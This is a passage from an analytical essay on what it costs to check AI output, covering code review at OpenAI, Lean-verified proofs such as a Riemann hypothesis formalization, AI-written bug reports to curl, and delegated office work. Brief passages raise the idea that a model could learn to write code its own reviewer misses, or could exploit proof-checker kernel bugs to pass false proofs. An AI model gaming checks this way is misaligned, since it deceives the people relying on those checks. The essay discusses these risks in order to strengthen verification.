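Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a similar result with different data. According to IT Brew, agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so AI effort is a poor replacement for human effort. In a standard production function with this elasticity and equal weights on both, doubling AI effort alone raises output by 21%, and no amount of additional AI effort can raise it by more than 26%.

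Faros, a company that sells engineering analytics, also has evidence on delays and on bugs that get past review. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request more than tripled, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* adds that the median wait for a first review rose by 157% and the median time in review by 442%.

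The newer figures in Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) now show a rise of only 14.5% in incidents per pull request, but a 125% rise in monthly incidents. If these figures describe the same teams, the number of pull requests has nearly doubled, so most of the additional incidents come from the larger number of changes. Time in quality assurance, the testing stage before release, is up by 301%. Faros has an interest in selling remedies, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in other ways. Still, these records give little support to the idea that easier machine checking has removed the overall burden of checking. Trębacz and colleagues report the opposite trend at OpenAI, where fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, but they give no figure.

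Passing tests doesn't show that a patch is ready to merge either. Tests let some bugs through, as the last section described, and they leave out much of what maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, care about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to judge 296 patches by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged.

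Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others were verbose or ignored the project's standards, problems that OpenAI's reviewer may leave out by design. The newest model in METR's test was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, so the share of patches rejected may be lower for current systems.

Reviewers could save time if they knew which parts of a change deserved attention. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that reviewers of AI-generated code usually don't know this, because a model presents every line with the same apparent confidence. A reviewer of a colleague's code knows the author's strengths and can ask questions. An automated reviewer whose warnings are usually correct could help by pointing out some of the parts that need attention.

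### What a review without comments is worth

A developer may assume that code is safe if the reviewer leaves no comments. Trębacz said in her talk that OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer this way, although it was not yet a prominent problem. The decision to favour precision makes such reliance more dangerous, because a reviewer that gives only high-confidence warnings leaves more bugs unreported.

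In the example with 200 pull requests, 10% contain a bug before review. Under the strict setting, 5.4% of those that get no comment still contain one. Suppose a careful human reading takes 20 minutes and finds every bug. Without an automated reviewer, the reading is worthwhile if a missed bug would do more harm than losing 200 minutes of the developer's time. After a review with no comments, that threshold rises to 370 minutes. The developer can then reasonably skip some readings, but not for code that handles payments or patient records, where a bug could do far more harm. Someone who thinks the reviewer finds 95% of bugs, when it finds only half, would put the threshold at about 3,600 minutes and skip many readings that are worth the time.

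People seem to be reviewing code less, but it's hard to say how much of this is over-reliance. Faros found a 76% rise in changes merged without review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of agent pull requests in popular repositories, though a maintainer can read a change without recording a review. When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take slightly more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that reviews of AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than reviews of human-written code. Developers may sensibly skip some reviews because the changes are low-risk, and may skip others because of their individual incentives, which a later section discusses.

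### When the reviewer and the generator are one model

The Codex model that writes code also reviews it, which is a common arrangement. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations let AI agents review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

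The reviewer may overlook the same mistakes that the generator makes, much as the AI judges in the last section often accepted the same wrong answers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a generator and a reviewer from the same model family have this problem.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared same-model and mixed-model reviews of 30 pieces of code and text generated by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One Opus review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the stronger of the outside models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. A small outside model was no better than Opus.

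Song planted the errors in his experiment, whereas the worry about Codex is that a model will miss its own mistakes. The experiment could therefore understate the benefit of using a different model for review. Its records of the same-model reviews are also incomplete, and Song excluded one run because he could not confirm where its findings came from.

A model might also learn to write code that its own reviewer doesn't flag. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say there is no clean way to measure it directly. They compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex's code and in human code, and conclude that it is similarly effective on both. This comparison can't rule out shared blind spots, because developers could still accept the reviewer's other comments at the usual rate even if it missed a whole class of Codex's mistakes. Another reason for caution is that recall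 falls faster on model-written code at low budgets.

A more direct test would have people read a random sample of pull requests on which the reviewer left no comments, like the random audits described earlier for weak checks. Reading 200 at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours. If 5.4% contain a bug and the readers find them all, they would find about 11 bugs that the reviewer missed. Separate samples of human and Codex code could show whether the reviewer misses more bugs in its own model's work, but samples of this size would reveal only a large difference.

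## AI-written mathematics: expert reading against machine-checked proof

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and a proof that passes is almost certainly valid. Two releases of AI-written mathematics in late 2026 differed in how far readers could rely on such checks. In October, OpenAI posted hundreds of papers, more than half of them without any formal code. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was released as formal code, and experts certified it the next day.

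### 722 papers and too few readers

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000.

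OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000. If the average leaves out failed problems, and each of those took as much computation as a solved one, each result cost about eleven times as much. An earlier batch of ten results was cheaper. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

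Expert reading is slower. If an expert needs 20 hours per paper, reading all 722 would take more than 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Few people can judge any given paper, so hiring more readers would help less than it does in software.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Errors thus came to light in 17 papers, or 2.4% of the release, in four days. The true share could be much higher, because these figures don't distinguish papers that nobody has read from papers in which an expert found nothing wrong.

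The withdrawals also show why it matters which papers experts read first. One paper in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently has a 95% chance of being right, the final result has only an 86% chance. If all three take about the same time to read, an expert should start with the two supporting papers, because an error in either could make it pointless to read the third.

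According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code.

### How a proof checker works

An author who uses Lean writes a statement and a proof of it. Lean translates the proof into a long expression that specifies, for each step, a rule of logic and the earlier results to which it applies. A small program called the kernel then checks each step. For example, if a step uses the theorem "A implies B" and a proof of A, the kernel accepts B only after confirming that the supplied proof establishes A. At the end, the kernel checks that the steps establish the statement the author wrote. It rejects the proof if any check fails.

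A sign error that invalidates an argument cannot pass this comparison, however convincing the surrounding text is. The check is as reliable for long proofs as for short ones, whereas a human reader gets tired. An invalid proof can pass only if the kernel has a bug, the rules of logic contradict each other, or the hardware fails. The false-accept rate is therefore close to zero, so the ceiling on precision described earlier for weaker tests hardly matters.

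Kernel bugs do occur. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), refers to two postmortems on kernel bugs from August 2026 and says that AI agents are very effective at finding such vulnerabilities. An agent that cannot find a proof might therefore look for a bug that lets a false one through, a concern that doesn't arise with human authors. A false-accept rate measured on ordinary mistakes would then be too low. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls the concern theoretical because he has not seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked to.

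The main protection is to run several checkers written by different people. A bug in one is unlikely to recur in another written from scratch in a different language, whereas AI judges often repeat each other's mistakes, as an earlier section described. A flaw in Lean's logic could still affect all the checkers.

Breitner's own checker, con-leche, addresses that risk. It comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the checker and the proof under his close supervision. Errors could still come from the compiler or other software that con-leche needs to run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

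### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof, which he made with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading 100 lines an hour, full time, would need about 85 years to finish it.

The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, on four grounds.

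1. The statement is right. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. Without this comparison, a definition buried in the 17 million lines could change the meaning of familiar symbols.
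4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's official kernel and both of Breitner's. They worked on an exported file that contains no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the original could interfere.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks he ran on the day of the release. One independent checker, nanoda, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, or about 37 thread-hours. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, or about 3.5 thread-hours. At five cents per thread-hour, the runs would cost about $1.85 and $0.17.

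Some checkers failed at first. Older versions of con-leche and its Rust translation did not support one construction in the proof, and another checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on 5 of 175,187 modules. A newer version of con-leche fixed the first problem, and Sutherland fixed the second by raising the limit. The output made clear that the checkers had not found an error in the proof, so there was no danger that anyone would discard a correct proof.

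Sutherland also listed the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. This is essential because an author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Alpöge's theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. One makes two statements equal if they imply each other, another is the axiom of choice, and the third concerns sets formed by grouping equivalent objects.

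### What people still have to read

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what the author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles even though it is false and cannot be proved.

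A mistake that makes a formal statement false does little harm, because nobody can then prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if a theorem required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would be true simply because no such n exists, and a one-line proof would pass every checker.

Suppose 90% of formal statements match the intended claim, 8% are too strong and false, and 2% are too weak. If every true statement gets a proof, about 98% of the proved statements match the intended claim. Requiring a proof removes the false statements, but someone has to read the rest to find the weak ones, because running more checkers won't catch them.

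How much there is to read depends on what Mathlib already defines.

| Result | What a person must read to know what it states | Time at 100 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | one short definition, already in Mathlib | minutes |
| OpenAI's earlier, weaker result on the same function | nine lines that use Mathlib's definition | minutes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines of new definitions | 56 hours |
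| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib | over 100 hours |

The definition of the Riemann hypothesis says that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes the negative even integers, as the conjecture always has, because the function has known zeros there. Alpöge's release also proves an analogous result for a wider family of functions, for which he had to write the statements himself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each clause in all these statements rules out. In two of Alpöge's own statements, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros, so replacing "<" with "≤" would make those statements false.

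The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved a formal version, but Xena reports having met no one who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence against a missing group, since an incomplete list would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that covers groups it shouldn't, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

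Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main result. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases (13%) the code does not state the main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and the presence of Lean code does not by itself show that the main result has been machine-checked.

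### When formalizing pays

Formalizing a proof costs a fixed amount once, and every later check is then cheap. Let F be that fixed cost, r the cost of reading the original proof carefully, and s the cost of reading the formal statement and running a checker. If n people each want to be sure of the result for themselves, formalizing is cheaper when F + ns < nr, or

n > F / (r − s).

Suppose formalizing costs $10,000, reading the proof takes 40 hours, reading the formal statement takes 2, and a reader's hour is worth $100. Then r is $4,000 and s is about $200, so formalizing saves money if there are at least three readers. If the proof takes only 5 hours to read, formalizing saves money only with at least 34 readers. If a reader's hour is worth $300, formalizing the 40-hour proof saves money even with one reader.

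Most mathematicians who use a theorem rely on a referee rather than checking the proof themselves. Suppose one referee spends $4,000 worth of time and leaves a 2% chance of an error, and each person who builds on a false result loses $10,000 worth of work. If m people build on the result, the expected total cost in dollars is 4,000 + 200m. If formalizing leaves a 0.1% chance that the statement is wrong, and one expert reads that statement for everyone, the total is 10,200 + 10m. Formalizing is then cheaper with 33 users or more. An important theorem can easily have that many, but many papers never do.

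The fixed cost seems to be falling quickly. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model can now verify their own results, and explains how. If F were $500 in the example, formalizing would cost less than the referee even if nobody used the result. Formal proof would then be the ordinary way to check a paper, and experts would spend their time on statements and definitions.

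Some formal checks are still expensive. When Anthropic asked Xena to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a much larger computation, a formal verification of the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 10⁸. It took more than 240,000 processor hours, which would cost about $12,000 at five cents an hour. The post praises the engineering but notes that nobody had doubted the result, so the computation had almost no value as a check.

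Cheap formalization could also cause problems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They warn that formalization done badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Definitions are one plausible source of such damage. If an AI-written library contains a slightly wrong definition, every theorem that uses it inherits the mistake, and each new theorem makes the mistake harder to correct. Vetting a definition before others build on it is therefore worth far more than vetting it for one theorem.

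Certification also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. After Alpöge's proof was certified, members of the Lean community wrote on their blog that they looked forward to work that would help explain the proof's new ideas. Mathematicians will still read important proofs, but they can look for the ideas and skip the routine calculations.

### Proofs about programs

The same tools can prove that a program meets a specification, a formal statement of what it should do. In principle, such proofs could replace the test suites discussed in earlier sections, which some wrong programs pass. But the specification may again omit a requirement. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a verifier will accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. *Verified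 but Vacuous* (Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) concerns a related problem in AI-written code, where a verifier accepts the code although the proof does not bind the specification.

Software is more exposed to this problem than pure mathematics. Many experts have read Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and every future proof about the hypothesis can use that definition. A company may need a new specification for each function. The same model that writes the program might also write the specification, and possibly nobody else will ever read it.

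A team can catch some weak specifications with little effort by running the verifier on programs known to be wrong. If a program that always returns an empty list passes, the specification needs another clause. *The Twenty Lines* does something similar with the Riemann statement, removing one clause at a time to see what each had excluded. Neither method catches a requirement that nobody thought of.

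Reading the specification can be worthwhile even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose 5% of specifications are so weak that any program passes, a model's programs are right 30% of the time, and the system samples for free until one passes. It then returns a right program on 96.5% of tasks. With the opening section's stakes of B = 100 and L = 400, the average value is 82.5 per task. Finding and correcting every weak specification would raise that average to 100, so reading them all is worthwhile if it costs less than 17.5 per task.

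## Bug reports to open-source projects: when senders pay little and maintainers pay for the check

People who send AI-written bug reports to software projects often create work for others, whereas an author who adds a machine-checked proof to a paper saves work for everyone who wants to check it. A report takes a minute to generate, but several people may need hours to find out whether it is true. curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, is an unusually well-documented case because its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports his team receives.

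### The end of curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty pays people for reporting vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. curl started its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for such reports (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). Six years later, Stenberg counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 104 described ordinary bugs.

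The share of genuine reports then fell. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by July, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were "AI slop". The curl team received two reports a week on average, but eight in the week before he wrote. Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

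By the end of the year there were more reports. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025 mentions twelve HackerOne submissions in a week, none confirmed. His *Daniel's week* of 27 December mentions nine more, one confirmed, and a 736-line report.

The curl team stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the team said that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith.

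### What a report costs the maintainers

If a share p of reports are right and reading one takes c hours, a team reads an average of 1/p reports, and spends c/p hours, for each vulnerability it finds. Suppose a report takes 3.5 hours, for instance because three or four people spend an hour each on it. If p falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the time spent per vulnerability rises from about 23 hours to 70. Reading is worthwhile only while pB exceeds c, as in the opening section, so finding a vulnerability now has to be worth more than 70 hours of the team's work, up from about 23.

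A fifth of the reports in the six-year count described an ordinary bug, which makes reading reports somewhat more worthwhile. If learning of such a bug is worth 5 hours of work, the benefit averages 1 hour per report, compared with the 3.5 hours that the average report takes.

The awards probably cost less than the time spent reading reports. By July 2025, the programme had paid just over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. With time valued at $100 an hour, reading cost about $2,300 per vulnerability when 15% of reports were right, and about $7,000 when 5% were.

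### What a report costs the sender

Sending a report is worthwhile for the sender when pR > w, where p is the probability of a reward, R is the reward, and w is the cost of writing the report. With a bounty of $500 and a writing cost of $1, this holds for any p above 0.002. At p = 0.002, senders break even on 500 reports that contain one vulnerability, while maintainers spend 1,750 hours reading them. Someone who put a day's work worth $200 into a report would need a p of at least 0.40 to break even. In his slides, Stenberg says that asking a language model for a security problem costs almost nothing.

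A deposit D, which the sender loses if the report is wrong, changes the condition to pR − w − (1−p)D > 0, or

p > (w + D) / (R + D).

A $50 deposit raises the sender's threshold from 0.002 to 51/550, or about 0.093. Ideally, the sender's threshold would equal the maintainers' own, c/B. If reading a report costs $350 and a vulnerability is worth $5,000 to the project after it has paid the bounty, the maintainers' threshold is 0.07, and a deposit of about $37 would raise the sender's to match.

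This only works if senders know their chances. Stenberg thinks many of them believe they are helping. Suppose a sender believes a report has a 50% chance of being right when the true chance is 2%. With a $50 deposit, he expects to gain $224 but loses $40 on average. He may stop after losing a few deposits, but until then the maintainers have to read his reports, and then those of the next person who makes the same mistake.

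### Better reports and more work

The number of reports fell after the bounty ended. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, was unsure why, because the curl team had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. The team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty.

The reports that arrived from then on were much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop had stopped being a problem and the confirmed share was back at 15% to 16%, while reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the bounty may have discouraged some of the worst senders. But when someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg (bagder) answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, which a change at curl could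 not explain.

By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). A correct report takes more work than an incorrect one, because someone has to write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code and publish an advisory. The table is based on an assumed 3.5 hours to assess each report and another 10 hours for each confirmed vulnerability.

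| | Average, 2019–2025 | Early July 2025 | Late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 1.7 | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmed share | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Vulnerabilities found per week | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Hours of work per week | 8 | 8 | 35 |
| Hours per vulnerability | 33 | 80 | 33 |

On these assumptions, each vulnerability takes no more time to find and fix than it did before AI-written reports, but the team works four times as many hours. The team can't solve the problem by ignoring the 2026 reports, because they are worth reading, unlike the slop that wasted its time in 2025. Stenberg wrote in May that he spent almost all his days on the good reports.

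The table leaves out ordinary bugs, which also need fixing. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* puts them at about 43% of reports earlier in 2026. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years.

Most of the flaws AI finds in curl are minor, which lowers B. Stenberg complains that some depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use. But an occasional serious flaw still matters in a library with an estimated thirty billion installations. In October, the team brought a release forward to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of which it rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). It had published only two others with that rating since 2021.

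### Entry conditions

In May 2025, the team began asking senders whether they had used AI, and banned anyone who sent slop, according to a post that Willison (2025) quotes. The question is no longer useful because every report in recent months has involved AI to some extent.

Stenberg wrote in the same post that he would charge senders if he could, but the team never tried a deposit. He later called a refundable fee rather hostile for a project that wants to be open, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. If the bounty is $500, a $50 deposit cuts the average gain per report from $74 to $31.50 for an honest newcomer whose reports have a 15% chance of being right. She also has a 44% chance of losing all of her first five deposits, or $250, which a student may not be able to risk. Returning the deposit for ordinary bugs too would help a lot, because about 58% of senders would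 get their money back at 2026 rates.

A deposit makes little sense without a bounty. A sender whose only reward is public credit she values at $20 needs a p of at least 0.05 to justify a report that costs her $1 to write. A $50 deposit would raise this threshold to 0.73 and exclude most reports worth reading. Ending the bounty already has much of the same effect as a deposit, but it also drives away skilled researchers who need the income.

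Reputation systems burden newcomers less, but they are easy to evade. HackerOne lowers a sender's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, and Stenberg found that this hardly deters people who can open a new account the next week. He has since asked for limits based on account age and on the number of reports per sender. Such limits would make honest newcomers wait instead of charging them money. They would also give a sender with fifty AI-generated findings a reason to pick out the best ones, so the sender would do some of the checking. But if all fifty were real, the sender would have to hold most of them back while users remain exposed.

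Projects can also require a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the problem. Writing one used to take considerable skill, so the requirement kept out careless senders and some honest beginners. Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. The requirement is therefore easier for newcomers to meet, and it still screens out invented bugs because a maintainer can run the reproducer. But a reproducer can't show that the behaviour is a vulnerability, since the behaviour may already be documented or may never be able to harm a user.

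AI triage, in which a model reads the reports first, has a similar weakness. In May 2026, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not released to the public, used it to scan curl's code. The system rechecked each finding before recording it and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that after several hours, curl's team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned.

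Even mediocre triage could save time, though. If it passes 90% of vulnerabilities and 40% of other reports, the team reads a little under half of all reports, and the reading time per vulnerability falls from 23 hours to 12. But a machine then rejects one in ten people who report a real vulnerability, and newcomers are less likely than established researchers to know whom to ask for a second look.

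Closing the inbox hurts honest senders the most while it lasts. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the curl team would handle no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with support contracts. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes this as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No company bought a contract to keep its access. The team feared a flood of reports in August, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026). That is about the usual rate, so most of the roughly thirty reports the team would normally have received in July had still not arrived by then.

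The main risk of a closure is that it delays a serious report. There have been three high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, so any given month has about a 4% chance of including such a report. The risk in 2026 was probably higher, since AI tools find more flaws and attackers can use the same tools.

Since 26 October, the team has instead asked senders to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public. This lets more people share the work, though each report takes as much work as before. Newcomers lose nothing and can learn from how the team assesses other reports. Users face more risk, because attackers can read about a flaw before the fix is released. The team has also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. It can't dismiss all low-severity reports, because a sender can appeal to the wider CVE programme, which assigns public identifiers to vulnerabilities.

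### Project Glasswing: when most of the reports are real

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in important software, using the Mythos Preview model, before attackers had similar models. Unlike people who send maintainers slop, Anthropic pays for much of the checking itself. Six outside security firms reproduce the findings, assess their severity and write reports for the maintainers.

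By 22 May, the firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 90.6% were valid and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2% valid, according to Anthropic (2026). Five in six candidates still had no outside review. The firms prioritize the most severe findings, so the unreviewed ones may be less reliable.

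The table combines these two sources with the May figures that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches and maintainers will decide not to fix some of the bugs. Anthropic describes human capacity to triage, report and patch as the bottleneck. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

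In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has since published more details. Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, used them in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* to question Anthropic's figures. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

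Garrity also found more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones, and therefore doubted the high share of valid findings. This is weaker evidence because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry also counts as withdrawn when someone edits its details and a new entry replaces it. But the same page confirms that many reported findings were duplicates, which Anthropic removed from its totals in November. Duplicates also count as valid, as do bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

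The share of findings that count as real depends heavily on the definition. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, most with reproducers. The curl team found a real problem in 41 of them (91%), close to the share that the security firms report for Glasswing, but considered only five (11%) to be vulnerabilities.

This difference also determines whether Anthropic should pay for a check before it sends a finding. Suppose a false report takes up 3.5 hours of maintainers' time. If 94% of findings are right, screening out the rest saves maintainers about 12 minutes per finding, which is less than almost any careful check would take. If only 11% are vulnerabilities and maintainers want only those, screening could save up to 3.1 hours per finding. To save that much, the firms would have to judge findings by each project's standard, which they may not know.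 By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without the outside check, some because maintainers had asked for unscreened findings.

Outsiders have a harder time speeding up repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for using Claude to secure open-source software, after $4 million in direct donations. The credits can pay for patches, but maintainers still have to review them. Companies that fix their own code seem to move faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic says this speed was largely because they don't depend on volunteers.

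A few of the suggested patches in the curl batch were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg described the results. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

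## Delegated work: when the person who should check does not bear the loss

People who send AI-written bug reports to curl leave the checking to its maintainers. In most offices, the person who gets an output from an AI model decides whether to check it, but the employer bears most of the loss if it is wrong. The employee and employer can then disagree about whether to check even if they agree on every probability. With the opening section's values of p = 0.90 and L = 400, a perfect check prevents an average loss of 40 and is worth its cost of 20. An employee who spends her own time on the check but bears only a quarter of the loss saves herself an average of 10 at a cost of 20, so she skips it.

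### A worker, an employer and an AI model

Huang and colleagues model this conflict. A worker can do each task by hand or delegate it to AI. If she delegates it, she chooses how much effort s, from 0 to 1, to put into checking the output. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. Workers differ in how much work a task takes them by hand and in their checking skill α. In the main example, a worker finds a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, so a worker with α = 0.5 who checks with full effort (s = 1) finds half of them.

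The default values give the institution that employs her more to gain and lose than she has.

| | Worker | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the task succeeds | 8 | 14 |
| Loss if it fails | 6 | 12 |
| Weight on the worker's costs | 1 | 0.3 |

The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time at no cost. If a task costs her 2.5 by hand, doing it herself is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 to her, and delegating it without a check is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. For the institution, her own work is worth 6.75 and unchecked delegation only 4.9. Unchecked delegation is therefore her best choice but the worse one for the institution, even though she knows exactly how often the AI is wrong and has no bias in its favour.

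Finding an error is also worth less to her than to the institution. Redoing the task costs 2.5 and has a 75% chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8, so a detected error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8 to her, compared with 18.75 to the institution. Since 35% of the AI's outputs are wrong, her first bit of checking has a benefit of 0.35 × 8 × 2α = 5.6α and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, so she checks only if α exceeds about 0.18. For the institution, the benefit is 13.1α and the cost is 0.3, so once she has delegated a task, it would want her to check if α exceeds about 0.02.

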